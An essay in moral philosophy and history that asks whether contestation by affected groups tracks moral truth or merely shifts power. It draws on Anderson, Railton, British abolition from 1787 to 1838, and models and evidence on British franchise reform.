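# Whether moral contestation by interested groups tracks moral truth or only shifts power

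## What it means for contestation to track moral truth

Moral contestation is organised challenge to a norm or law by argument, protest, voting, strike or refusal. The people who engage in it usually belong to an affected group, one that the disputed norm directly burdens or benefits. For example, enslaved people resisted slavery, and people without the vote campaigned to get it. Many philosophers credit such struggles with much of what most people now regard as moral progress.

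The obvious objection is that interested groups press their own interests whether or not they are right. An emancipatory claim is a demand to remove a disadvantage that the claimants bear and others do not, while an exclusionary claim is a demand to impose a disadvantage on another group or keep one in place. Supporters of either kind of claim can be passionate, numerous and willing to make sacrifices, and either kind can win. On a power-shift explanation, norms change because the balance of power or material interest changed, whatever the merit of the claims. The question is therefore whether justified claims succeed more often than unjustified ones, and how anyone could find out.

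Before the Civil War, many enslaved people in the American South rebelled by breaking tools, walking off the plantation without a pass or escaping to the North. William Henry Brisbane, a Baptist minister and slaveholder in South Carolina, edited a proslavery paper. Elizabeth Anderson (2014) recounts in *The Quest for Free Labor* that in 1835 Brisbane read a textbook chapter that attacked slavery as a violation of the slaves' right to personal liberty. The chapter shook him, and he found that he could not refute it without rejecting republican principles, but at first he went on justifying slavery. Both the rebels and Brisbane argued from interest, since the rebels stood to gain their freedom and Brisbane stood to keep his property. If an interest in the outcome discredits a claim, it discredits both of theirs. Most people will want to resist that conclusion, but it is difficult to do so without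 simply asserting that the rebels were right.

### How contestation could correct moral judgment

Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, holds that the rebel and the owner differ in their relation to power, and that power damages moral judgment in a way that contestation can repair. Agnes Tam reconstructs the argument from Anderson's papers of 2014 to 2016 in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*. It starts with unaccountable power, the ability to enforce one's wishes on people who cannot answer back. Following the pragmatist John Dewey, Anderson thinks that people with such power find it extraordinarily hard to tell what they want from what is right. When a duty conflicts with their desires, they distort the facts or the principle, often without noticing, so that the duty shrinks or no longer applies.

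Anderson's best example is Nicolas de Condorcet, the French Enlightenment philosopher, who accepted that slavery violated universal human rights but still wanted emancipation to be gradual. According to Tam, he imagined that people freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, that the plantation economy would collapse, and that the former masters were fit to teach their former slaves how to handle freedom. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson points out that Condorcet, on the same principle, demanded equal rights for women without any delay. The comparison suggests bias, but it fits less well with a theory about power alone, because Condorcet was also a man in a society that men ran. Distance may partly explain the difference, since he lived among women and far from the colonies.

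One way contestation can counter such bias is by supplying information that the powerful lack or have reason to ignore. Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier and better treated than wage workers in the North. Anderson points out in the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview that a steady stream of slaves escaped north, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. The escapes are good evidence against the slaveholders' claim, even though the runaways were interested parties, because flight was dangerous and contented people would have had little reason to attempt it.

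Information has no effect if its intended audience can ignore it, so contestation must also force a hearing. Anderson remarks that southern segregationists were happy to set aside a table and let people talk forever. Disruption ends this by making it hard for the powerful to carry on as usual. In an early case from Tam's work, slaves in the French Caribbean and the American South escaped, broke tools and defended themselves against violent masters. The authorities eventually responded with concessions such as free Saturday afternoons and a right to lodge formal complaints of abuse.

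Finally, people who fight for a right show that they are capable of exercising it. Much of the case for slavery and for gradual emancipation rested on the belief that black people were unfit for freedom, and slaves who freed themselves and served in wars undercut that belief. Black abolitionists also corrected their white allies, who tended to think of slavery as cruelty calling for pity and protection, by asking for full political and legal rights. Anderson argues that after emancipation, freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States contested the terms on which they would work, and that the resulting labour regimes left them freer than the abstract moral arguments of many white abolitionists would have.

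Anderson likens contestation to the double-blind trial, which corrects for wishful thinking in medicine. Conclusions reached this way deserve more confidence, she argues, but are not "necessarily true". Researchers can compare blinded with unblinded trials of the same treatment, but historical cases don't allow such a controlled comparison. In her main cases, abolition and the civil rights movement, the challengers won, and nearly every reader today is glad they did. To judge how well contestation detects moral error, we also need to examine cases where it helped a bad claim win or a good one lose.

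Changes of heart are also hard to interpret. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* retells Anderson's story of John Newton, a deeply religious man who took part in the slave trade without scruple. He looked back on it in horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. Anderson's account predicts this order of events, but we would see the same order if Newton had moved with the opinion around him.

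A deeper worry is that refusal alone does not show which side is right. Anderson is a contractualist: she takes the principles of right and wrong to be those that people can will together. When hundreds of thousands organise against an institution, she infers that people cannot will it together. But the whites who insisted on segregation were also refusing something, and the number of people on each side does not distinguish their refusal from that of the people they segregated. On Anderson's account, the difference is that the segregationists' view was already in force and protected from criticism, so their protest did little to correct the existing bias. This reply is sensible when the protesters are at the bottom of the hierarchy, but it helps much less with a movement whose members are weak relative to their employers or their government and strong relative to the people they want to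 keep out.

### Unrest as feedback

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes a mechanism that can work even if nobody's moral reasoning improves. Railton starts from a standard he calls "social rationality". An arrangement is socially rational to the extent that it would be rational to approve of it, under full and vivid information, if the interests of everyone potentially affected counted equally. Because of the information condition, these interests are objective ones, which may differ from what people happen to want. Railton proposes that how morally right a practice is depends on how closely it approximates this standard.

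A society that heavily discounts the interests of one group has a potential for dissatisfaction and unrest. This potential may lie dormant for a long time if members of the group have learned to want little, are too scattered or too weak to mobilise, or face overwhelming repression. It becomes active when circumstances change, for instance when repression weakens, the group gains new resources, or its members stop believing that change is impossible. The group and its allies then press for fuller recognition of its interests. This pressure pushes towards social rationality because it favours giving weight to more of the people affected. Railton cites the rebellions against feudal estates and the later movements over religious restrictions, suffrage, civil rights and collective bargaining.

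Belief plays a small part in this. Even when everyone in a society thinks it just, discounting a group's interests can lead to alienation, low morale and a decline in effective authority well before anyone changes their mind. Historians of revolt, Railton notes, commonly find that long-suffering groups often act only when someone threatens their customary entitlements, and that their stated aims are frequently conservative and parochial. Their unrest may still help to bring about arrangements that concede more to people who previously counted for little. For Anderson, by contrast, it matters a good deal that contestation makes people reason.

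At most, Railton claims an uneven long-run trend towards including the interests of groups "capable of some degree of mobilization", and only under favourable conditions. Under other conditions he would expect the opposite, even in the long run. Plantation slavery in the New World, for example, appeared late in world history and lasted for hundreds of years. The same mechanism that brings some interests in can also push out others that were previously included, although a group excluded this way becomes a new source of unrest. Children and future generations cannot mobilise at all, so norms can come to protect them only if other people take up their interests as their own. Railton says little about how this happens.

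He also predicts that norms will approach social rationality soonest where nearly everyone has similar interests and nearly everyone could harm the others, as with theft, aggression and broken promises. He expects norms to lag where some people can infringe on the interests of others far more easily than the reverse, and his examples are slavery, authoritarian government, caste and gender inequality. Anderson prescribes contestation for cases of this sort. The two accounts are compatible, but Railton's implies that feedback will be weakest for the most serious wrongs.

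Another problem with reading unrest as a signal is that the pressure a group exerts depends on how much trouble it can cause as well as on how badly its interests fare. A privileged group that is losing an unfair advantage will also be dissatisfied, and it often has more money, better organisation and closer ties to government. Its complaint carries little weight by Railton's standard, which counts everyone's interests equally, but it may still be able to exert considerable pressure.

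### Where a claim comes from and what it says

Both accounts accept that people contest norms out of interest. This is less damaging than it sounds, because a belief that arises from self-interest can still have impartial content. The runaway has a strong selfish reason to assert that nobody may own another human being, but the rule she asserts is impartial, since it would protect the slaveholder from enslavement exactly as it protects her. The owner's claim that people of his kind may own people of hers lacks this generality.

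The origins of a moral belief can be relevant to whether it is justified. Nicholas Smyth (2020), in *A genealogy of emancipatory values*, observes that some philosophers of science once entirely separated a belief's justification from the process that produced it. Most epistemologists now reject that separation, he notes, because facts about the process can be evidence of reliability. A listener therefore has some reason to discount the bare word of an interested party, whether slave or owner, and to ask for support that does not depend on it. A debunking explanation goes further by explaining why people hold a belief without assuming that the belief is true, as the philosopher Nathan Cofnas has attempted for the spread of liberal values. If such an explanation succeeds, it removes a reason for holding the belief but does not show that the belief is false.

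Impartial language is also not a reliable sign of impartial content. Railton remarks that "ideology is the respect partisans show to impartiality": people who fight for a faction generally feel obliged to say that everyone would gain. Slaveholders did this when they appealed to the welfare of their slaves. Smyth finds the same habit in recent xenophobic movements, where some members want to keep migrants out because, they say, migrants take jobs and resources from the poorest citizens. He thinks this argument may well be unjustified and false. If sincere, though, it appeals to the plight of the worst-off, as emancipatory movements do. Assessing it requires checking the facts about jobs, then asking whether the migrants' own poverty counts for anything.

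### Truth with and without realism

The idea of tracking moral truth may seem to presuppose moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* entry contrasts realists, who understand moral progress as discovery, with pragmatists, who understand it as getting better at identifying and solving the practical problems of living together, with no fixed standard to reach. Some realists, such as Railton, take moral facts to be facts about human beings, what matters to them and how their ways of living affect it, rather than anything otherworldly.

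The question makes sense whether or not moral realism is true. A realist asks whether true moral claims win more often than false ones. Someone who rejects realism can still think that some claims are better justified than others, because they rest on accurate information, are coherent, or would be acceptable to everyone who has to live with them. They can then ask whether those claims win more often. In *Moral Teleology*, Hanno Sauer defends the idea that social change tends towards moral improvement, while denying that this requires mind-independent moral facts. From here on, "justified" can stand for whichever of these standards the reader prefers.

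Two positions make the question trivial. If no moral claim is ever better justified than another, contestation has nothing to track. If a norm is right merely because a society has come to accept it, contestation tracks moral truth perfectly, but only because any norm it gets a society to accept is right by definition.

### The tracking ratio

With that settled, tracking has a simple definition. Leverage is a group's ability to impose costs on, or withhold benefits from, those who can grant its demand. Compare claims whose backers have the same leverage, and divide one probability of success by the other:

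tracking ratio = P(success, given a justified claim) ÷ P(success, given an unjustified claim)

Contestation tracks moral truth if the ratio is above 1. If the ratio is 1, a claim's victory is no evidence about the claim's merit. If it is below 1, the victory is evidence against the claim.

Suppose that groups with equal leverage press 200 justified and 200 unjustified claims, and that 40% of the justified claims succeed but only 20% of the unjustified ones do. The ratio of the success rates is 2, and two thirds of the winning claims are justified (80 of 120). If both kinds succeeded 30% of the time, 60 of each would win, and a claim's success would be no evidence that it was justified. Even when the ratio is 2, defeat is only weak evidence that a claim is unjustified, because 120 of the 280 losing claims, or 43%, are justified.

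The odds that a winning claim is justified equal the odds before the contest multiplied by the ratio of the success rates, so the mix of claims matters as well as the ratio. If there are 100 justified and 300 unjustified claims, and the success rates are still 40% and 20%, then 40 justified and 60 unjustified claims win. Contestation tracks moral truth as well as it did before, but most of the winning claims are unjustified.

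The clause about equal leverage is essential because unequal leverage alone can make contestation appear to track moral truth. In the table below, also invented, groups with high leverage win half the time and groups with low leverage win a tenth of the time, regardless of the merit of their claims.

| Who presses the claim | Justified claims won | Unjustified claims won |
|---|---|---|
| High-leverage groups | 75 of 150 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
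| Low-leverage groups | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 150 (10%) |
| All groups together | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

The success rates in the bottom row are the same as the earlier ones. A historian who looked only at the totals would report a ratio of 2, but that ratio arises only because strong groups had more of the good claims.

The distortion can also run the other way, and this is perhaps more likely for emancipatory claims, since oppressed groups tend to be weak. Suppose merit doubles a claim's chances of success, from 30% to 60% for strong groups and from 10% to 20% for weak ones. Weak groups press 160 of the 200 justified claims, and strong groups press 160 of the 200 unjustified ones. Then 56 justified and 52 unjustified claims succeed. Overall, justified claims succeed only about 1.08 times as often as unjustified ones, so the totals almost completely hide the tracking.

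Holding leverage equal is hard in practice. A just cause may win allies because it is just, and allies bring money, votes and the power to disrupt. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, Anderson describes how televised violence against civil rights protesters embarrassed people in the North, and how northern businesses then pressed their southern branches to desegregate. A historian who counts that commercial pressure as leverage and adjusts for it may also remove some of the effect of merit, but one who leaves it out may mistake a business decision about reputation for moral insight. The best approach is probably to measure what a group could have imposed before it had persuaded anybody, and to examine separately why its allies joined.

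The ratio also covers only the claims that somebody presses. It leaves out groups that are too scattered or too frightened to press claims, or that have learned to expect too little, as well as children and the unborn. A society could therefore have an excellent tracking ratio and still ignore its worst-off members.

### The circularity problem

In the examples so far, claims were already labelled as justified or unjustified. In real cases, we have to sort past claims ourselves before we can estimate the ratio, and we need a standard for doing so that does not depend on who won.

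Sorting claims into justified and unjustified is hard because people alive now learned much of their morality in societies that earlier victories had shaped. If they sort claims by their own convictions, they will tend to count the winning claims as justified, and the ratio will be high even if contestation has only ever tracked power. In the extreme case, where every winner counts as justified because it won, the unjustified success rate is zero and the ratio has no upper limit. Smyth makes this point against philosophers who assume that their present values are true and then describe the history that led to them as progress. A slave owner, he says, could run "a precisely symmetrical argument" for slavery. Smyth asks for signs of progress that people who are not already committed to emancipatory values could reasonably recognise, much as someone can tell from longer lives that medicine has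 improved without first accepting modern medical theory.

Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, also asks how to tell whether a change is progress without presupposing the answer, and proposes to judge the process that produced it. If a society changed its norms by reducing bias, or by trying new ways of living and learning from the results, there is reason to think the new norms are better. This partly avoids the circularity, because one can settle some of the relevant questions, such as whether slaves were content or whether freed people would form vengeful mobs, without a view on the morality of slavery. But a slave owner who conceded every such fact could still maintain that some people are inferior by nature and that their suffering counts for less. Calling his view a bias, rather than a different starting point, assumes that their interests should count equally with his.

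## Britain's abolition of the slave trade and slavery, 1787–1838

Anderson takes some of her main evidence from Britain, where a mass movement pushed Parliament to end the slave trade and then to free the slaves in British colonies. Hardly anyone now doubts that the abolitionists were right. This is only one case of a justified claim succeeding, but historians have studied it closely enough to ask whether it succeeded through merit or power, and how much the enslaved themselves contributed.

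### From the slave trade to the end of apprenticeship

In 1787 Quakers and their allies, including Thomas Clarkson and Granville Sharp, founded a committee in London to campaign against the slave trade. William Wilberforce led the cause in Parliament. They did not yet campaign against slavery itself, because they expected it to wither once planters could no longer buy captives from Africa. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), count 102 petitions to Parliament in 1788 and 519 in 1791–92. The 519 petitions carried about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of the country's adult men. Many consumers also boycotted sugar and rum. Anderson (2014), in *Interview by Simon Cushing*, credits these campaigners with inventing the social movement, including its local chapters, slogans, book tours and report cards on legislators. She grants that such movements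 are not inherently progressive.

The House of Commons passed bills against the slave trade in 1792 and 1793, but the House of Lords set them aside. The French Revolution then turned conservatives against reform of any kind, and the Commons narrowly rejected six more bills between 1795 and 1805. By 1806 the fear of revolution had receded and a new government wanted abolition. That year Parliament banned the trade to colonies that Britain had recently captured from France. Ministers argued that France would probably get these colonies back, so continuing the trade would strengthen an enemy. In 1807 Parliament banned the trade completely.

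Planters went on treating their slaves as before, so in 1823 abolitionists began a second campaign, this time for emancipation. In 1831 slaves in Jamaica revolted. Planter-led militias killed hundreds of black people, burned Methodist and Baptist churches and tried to court-martial two missionaries. The Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote to more of the middle class, and in May 1833 abolitionists delivered some 5,000 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures. That August, Parliament passed an Act to free more than 800,000 people.

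Before freeing enslaved people, the Act made them serve an "apprenticeship" of five to seven years, during which they still had to work under coercion. They received no compensation, while their owners received £20 million, about 5% of GDP at the time according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). Most abolitionists opposed the payment because they denied that anyone could own a person. But upper-class members still dominated Parliament, and they did not want to set a precedent against private property. By 1837 owners were treating apprentices no better than slaves, and campaigners complained that the country had paid for an emancipation that had not happened. After another round of petitions, the government ended apprenticeship in August 1838, two years early.

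### Had slavery stopped paying?

Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, denied that humanitarian feeling had ended British slavery. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), as the historian David Brion Davis explains in The New York Review of Books, Williams argued that the American War of Independence had started an irreversible decline in the British Caribbean. The planters had exhausted soil, debts and inefficient labour, and they depended on a protected British market for which they produced too much. Meanwhile, British capitalism was moving towards free trade and had less reason to support them. Williams admired the abolitionists as propagandists, but insisted that "overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition" of the trade, and in 1833 emancipation. If he was right, abolition fits the power-shift explanation very well.

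In *Econocide*, Drescher (1977) answered Williams with figures for British overseas trade, the kind of evidence Williams had relied on. The title refers to the damage Parliament did to a thriving business under public pressure. Trade with the West Indies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. By Kaufmann and Pape's figures, its share of all British overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–07, when British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar. The long decline began only after Parliament had cut off the supply of new labour. In the 35 years after abolition of the slave trade, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

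Davis agrees that Drescher undercut a vital part of the Williams thesis, but points out that Drescher never explained why so many people at the time believed the West Indies were failing. Perhaps the older colonies, such as Barbados, shaped opinion more than the rich new ones did. If so, members of Parliament may have underestimated what they were giving up.

Williams's thesis fits the abolition of slavery in 1833 somewhat better, though not in the way he intended. British colonies still exported more sugar than Cuba and Brazil together, but their lead was shrinking, largely because the 1807 ban on the slave trade had raised their labour costs. The number of MPs who reliably supported the planters fell from 35–56 in the mid-1820s to 12–19 in 1833. Economic decline may have contributed to this loss of support, but the abolitionists had caused much of that decline by securing the ban.

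Wright (2020) argues in *Slavery and Anglo-American capitalism revisited* that slavery had once been vital to British industry and commerce but was no longer needed by the nineteenth century, a more modest version of Williams's view. This is compatible with Drescher's figures, since a trade can be lucrative for the people in it without being essential to the country. Wright's argument would help explain why Britain could afford abolition, but not why so many people wanted it.

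### What Britain gave up

Kaufmann and Pape tried to measure Britain's sacrifice. They define a costly moral action as one that a state justifies on moral grounds and that, on balance, harms its own citizens' material interests. They estimated each of Britain's losses from 1808 to 1867, when Cuba banned further slave imports, as an average yearly share of national income.

| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
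|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05% |
| Payment to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs duties that the government no longer collected | 0.08% |
| Income from trading in slaves and from supplying the traders | 0.55% |
| Exports no longer sold in West Africa | 0.17% |
| Exports no longer sold in the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
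| Dearer sugar for households in Britain | 0.24% |

Their total is 1.78% a year for sixty years. The eight items add up to 1.95%, and match the stated total only if exports to West Africa are left out, perhaps because these overlap with the supplies to slave traders. Either figure is large compared with untied development aid from rich countries, which averaged 0.23% of GNP between 1975 and 1996. About 5,000 Britons also died suppressing the trade, mainly of disease.

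The patrols and the payment to owners make up only 0.14%. Most of the rest is a guess at the income Britons would have earned if they had kept trading in slaves and supplying the slave colonies. It is also odd to count the £20 million as a national loss, because most planters lived in England, so much of the money moved from British taxpayers to British slave owners. The total is therefore uncertain, but only very large errors would turn the cost into a profit.

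Many supporters of abolition knew it would cost them money. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. Officials projected that the £20 million in compensation to slave owners would require a 4% rise in taxes for ten years, in a country already deep in debt. From 1835 to 1846 consumers also paid at least £5 million a year extra because import duties protected free-grown British sugar. But in 1846 Parliament gave in to popular pressure for cheaper sugar and equalised the duties, and demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba rose sharply.

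The naval patrols survived attempts to end them. Marginal Revolution reports that the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied Parliament's votes on withdrawing the patrols and found that ideology was the dominant factor in support for keeping them. This counts against a purely economic explanation, although a vote cast on principle can look the same in the record as one cast to please principled constituents.

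### Conscience, religion and party

People who act against their economic interest are not necessarily acting on an impartial moral judgment. The movement's core supporters were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. Most of them believed God punishes nations as well as individuals, and many people took the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as a sign of his anger. For someone who believed this, abolition was partly self-protection. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown also traces the movement's start to the American Revolution, though he stresses the new political and moral values that came with it.

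Dissenters also had grievances of their own. The law barred them from universities and various public offices and made them pay tithes to the Anglican Church. In the West Indies, planters harassed and sometimes killed Dissenting missionaries. Many Dissenters came to see the planters, the aristocracy and the established church as a single corrupt power, and to see an attack on slavery as an attack on all three.

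Kaufmann and Pape conclude that this programme of religious and political reform at home did more to end slavery than any belief in the equal worth of all human beings. They add that abolition also needed luck, because the Dissenters were never near a majority, but at several points the main parties needed their support or the respectability that came with their cause. This explanation is largely about shifts in power, though it leaves some room for the merit of the moral argument. Dissenters condemned slavery because they thought that Africans, as children of God, possessed reason and could be saved. That premise is reasonably impartial, even if they also had other motives for acting on it.

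Before 1807 the two sides had similar numbers of committed supporters in the Commons. Wilberforce could count on about thirty members, and the planters and slave traders on between twenty and thirty-six. Testing whether contestation tracks moral truth requires sides this evenly matched, and here the justified side won. The sides differed much more outside the Commons, where the planters had wealth and aristocratic sympathy and the abolitionists had the petitions. By 1833, according to Davis, signatures for immediate emancipation outnumbered those against it by more than 250 to one. That ratio may reflect political strength, or it may be a sign that the abolitionists had the better case and people recognised it.

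### The enslaved and the petitioners

Most of the petitioners were white Britons, so the affected group made up only a small part of the successful movement. The former slaves Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, with others, formed an abolitionist group called the Sons of Africa, and their books helped refute the idea that Africans were naturally slavish or incapable. Cugoano was unusual in demanding an end to slavery itself as early as 1787. The white leaders took up that demand only in 1823, after their hope that slavery would die out without the trade had proved wrong. This modestly supports Anderson's view that affected people understand their situation better than sympathetic outsiders do.

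Tam argues that the campaign of 1787–1807 does not fit Anderson's theory that the powerless correct the bias of the powerful by contending with them directly and as equals. She points out that slaves have rebelled throughout history, so their resistance cannot by itself explain a breakthrough in those twenty years. She also does not think there was much bias to correct. In her view, most Britons already knew that slavery was wrong, and its defenders in Britain appealed to the national economy rather than claiming that slaves were unfit for freedom. She thinks the real puzzle is why people who knew it was wrong did nothing.

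Tam's answer starts from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's theory of social norms. A group has a norm when its members have jointly committed to it, and each then expects the others to comply because they belong to the group. Someone can privately find a norm cruel and still follow it, as many parents in imperial China did when they bound their daughters' feet. Telling such people that the practice is wrong does little good. They need to hear from fellow members that it betrays something the group stands for. Tam calls this appeal to shared commitments "We"-reasoning.

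She argues that the commitment that mattered in Britain was to national honour, which Britons associated with prosperity, property and trade until the 1770s. Both sides later agreed that Britons stood for freedom, but defenders of the slave trade meant the freedom to buy and sell, while abolitionists meant freedom from arbitrary power. The abolitionists could cite a 1772 ruling, in a case Sharp had brought, against a master who wanted to ship a runaway slave back to the colonies. The public took the ruling to mean that slavery was a colonial corruption of English law. Abolitionists later called the planters "colonials" and slavery a "national sin", so supporting the trade came to seem un-British.

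Tam is right that the enslaved did not take part as equals, but her claim about what Britons already knew is less secure. She quotes Robert Bisset, a writer of the time, who recalled that the whole nation had once accepted property in Africans and that even opponents of arbitrary power had not questioned its justice. If Bisset was right, many people had something to learn. The prejudice that Tam finds missing from the debate before 1807 appears in 1833, when Parliament imposed apprenticeship partly because it feared that slaves freed at once would be unprepared for civil society, much the same mistake that Condorcet had made.

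Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, doubt causal stories of this kind, including Tam's. Showing that public appeals changed people's minds would require evidence that individuals heard the appeals before they changed their views, and that something else, such as pressure to conform, did not cause the change. Speakers may instead be joining a shift that is already under way. Tam gives good evidence that abolitionists used patriotic language, but much less evidence that this language persuaded people to sign petitions. The same doubt applies to Anderson's claim that the movement made the public reflect.

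If honour did move them, the case is weaker evidence that contestation tracks moral truth than it first appears, because Britons had earlier appealed to honour in support of the slave trade. "We"-reasoning can serve anything a group can take pride in. Tam accepts that it does not by itself push a group towards change when every member is ignorant of a wrong or afraid to speak up, and that outside challenges may then be necessary. She also says that the judge in the 1772 case would not have ruled as he did if slave resistance had not led white people to see a black man as a man.

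### Why Parliament acted in 1833

The Jamaican uprising is the strongest candidate for a direct contribution by the enslaved to abolition. It came about two years before the Act and made slavery look dangerous to keep. In 1832 Thomas Buxton, who had succeeded Wilberforce as the abolitionists' leader in Parliament, warned the Commons of a civil war in the colonies in which the English people and Heaven would side with the slaves. The planters' revenge also disgusted much of the British public, and the churches they burned belonged to denominations central to the abolitionist movement.

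Abolitionists had already made emancipation a major issue in the elections of 1830 and 1831, before news of the revolt in Jamaica could have had any effect, but they lacked a sympathetic Parliament. After the Reform Act, Dissenters made up about 21% of the electorate, and voters elected between 140 and 200 candidates who had pledged to support emancipation. Even then, the government delayed until Buxton threatened to introduce his own motion. Kaufmann and Pape mention the revolt only briefly and attribute emancipation mainly to these votes. The sequence of elections supports their view, but they looked for the causes of British policy in British politics and may have underrated the revolt, which could well have brought emancipation forward by some years.

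In Cuba, by contrast, the authorities responded to a revolt in 1844 with harsh repression of free black people, and a law of 1845 forbade searches of plantations for illegally imported slaves. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christopher Brown argues that slaves in many civilisations periodically attacked slavery, but no lasting moral campaign against it succeeded before the British one. Haiti, which left the slave economy after its revolt of 1791, is the major exception. Elsewhere, rebels seem to have needed allies with some influence over the government.

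The British allies of the enslaved mostly had little to gain materially and stood to pay higher taxes and sugar prices. Economic interest therefore explains their behaviour poorly, and moral learning explains it better, even allowing for the religious fear and national pride that came with it. But this also makes Britain a weak example of people achieving moral progress by fighting for their own interests, since the enslaved, who had the greatest interest in abolition, had no vote on it. The clearest sign of their lack of leverage is the 1833 Act, which compensated the owners and required the enslaved to go on working for them.

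## The vote for British workers and women, 1832–1928

The Reform Act of 1832, which gave the abolitionists a sympathetic Parliament, was the first of several laws that widened the British electorate. Acts of 1867 and 1884 gave the vote to many working men, and acts of 1918 and 1928 gave it to women. Nearly everyone now thinks these groups' claims to the vote were just. But the men who already held power had to agree to share it, and a shift in power can explain why they agreed even if nobody persuaded them. Economists have developed this explanation in enough detail to test it.

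### Why an elite under threat gives up the vote

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the rich let poor people vote to avoid a revolution, even though poor voters would probably vote to tax them. A promise to keep paying the poor instead would not be credible, because the rich have no reason to honour it once the danger has passed. The vote solves this problem by letting the poor set future taxes themselves. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) cited this work in its background paper for that year's economics prize.

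In the model, each year is either quiet or dangerous. In a dangerous year the poor could seize the country's wealth, although the fighting would destroy part of it. The elite moves first and can do nothing, redistribute money for that year only, or extend the vote permanently. The poor then decide whether to revolt. The elite would lose everything in a revolution, so it gives up as little as it can to prevent one.

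Let N be a poor person's yearly income without redistribution, D their income in a democracy and R their income after a revolution. Let q be the chance that any given year is dangerous, and β the value today of a pound received next year. Redistribution in dangerous years only is then worth, as a yearly average seen from a dangerous year,

T = D − β(1 − q)(D − N)

The elite concedes the vote when T < R < D, which means that temporary payments would not prevent a revolution but democracy would.

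Suppose four fifths of the people earn £50 a year and the rest earn £300, so the average is £100. No government taxes above 40%, because people would switch to untaxed work at home. Everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. A democracy taxes at 40%, so a poor person keeps £30 of their earnings and receives £40. A revolution would destroy half of all income and leave the poor to share the rest. Let β be 0.9.

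| Outcome | Yearly value to a poor person |
|---|---|
| No redistribution | £50.00 |
| Redistribution in dangerous years, if 1 year in 10 is dangerous | £53.80 |
| Revolution | £62.50 |
| Redistribution in dangerous years, if 7 years in 10 are dangerous | £64.60 |
| Democracy | £70.00 |

When danger is rare, the poor would rather revolt than accept temporary payments, so the elite extends the vote. Each rich person's income then falls from £300 to £220, but a revolt would leave them with nothing. When danger is frequent, the poor can count on being paid most years, so the elite can keep power to itself. Between these cases the prediction is less clear, because people who expect to get the vote at the next crisis may accept money at this one. Acemoglu and Robinson amended their formal result in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018), and *Democratization as a Continuous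 Choice* (2020) responded to the correction.

The model therefore predicts, surprisingly, that a well-organised working class is less likely to win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state from Bismarck while Britain and France extended the franchise. But Germany is an awkward example because all men over 25 could vote there after 1870, although parliament could not appoint ministers and landlords controlled how people voted in the countryside.

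The model's predictions don't depend on whether the poor deserve the vote. Still, in a more unequal society, revolution is more attractive and temporary payments are less likely to prevent it. If extreme inequality is unjust, the threat of revolution will tend to be greatest where the poor have the strongest claim to the vote, which is close to what Railton expects of unrest in general. But the threat also grows with the amount of wealth that would survive the fighting, which has no bearing on justice.

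### The Swing riots and the election of 1831

One piece of evidence for the theory is a speech in which Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the bill for the 1832 Act, said that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". However, Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that Acemoglu and Robinson misread Grey's statements. Speeches are weak evidence here in any case, since a reformer who wants votes in Parliament has good reason to exaggerate the danger of revolution.

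Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, looked instead at how people voted after seeing violence near their homes. Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, farm labourers across much of England burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines, extorted money from farmers and signed threatening letters as the imaginary Captain Swing. Most of the riots fell between two general elections, and the second, in 1831, was in effect a referendum on parliamentary reform. Whigs and Radicals supported the reform bill, and nearly all Tories opposed it.

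Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies. They compared this count with the share of seats that reformers won in 1831, adjusting for each constituency's past voting, economy, voting rules and degree of control by a patron. Each additional riot within 10 km was associated with an increase of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share.

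The labourers may have rioted where reform was already becoming popular. To account for this, Aidt and Franck used the fact that the riots started around Sevenoaks in Kent and spread along the roads. Travel time from Sevenoaks predicts how many riots a constituency had, and they argue that it should have affected the change in the constituency's vote only through the riots. This method gives an effect of 2.53 points per riot, about five times the estimate without it.

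The evidence that the riots helped the reformers is fairly convincing. The riots do not predict the results of the 1830 election, which mostly took place before them. Riots 50 to 75 km away made no detectable difference in 1831, so voters seem to have reacted to what they or their neighbours had seen. The size of the effect is much less certain. On the smaller estimate, the riots alone would have raised the reformers' average share from 42.9% to 48.1%, but it actually rose to 56.6%. Aidt and Franck call this about half of the increase, but it is closer to two fifths. Their larger estimates would account for the whole increase, and they conclude that reformers would not have won a majority without the riots.

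The election was only one of five hurdles the bill had to clear, and the study cannot explain why the Whig leaders wanted reform. Aidt and Franck think that reform would have come anyway, just not in 1832. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), they studied an earlier hurdle, the Commons vote of March 1831, which the bill survived by 302 to 301. They found that peaceful agitation and mass support played an important role in how members voted. Violence in towns had some influence, but the rural riots that moved voters in the countryside apparently had none.

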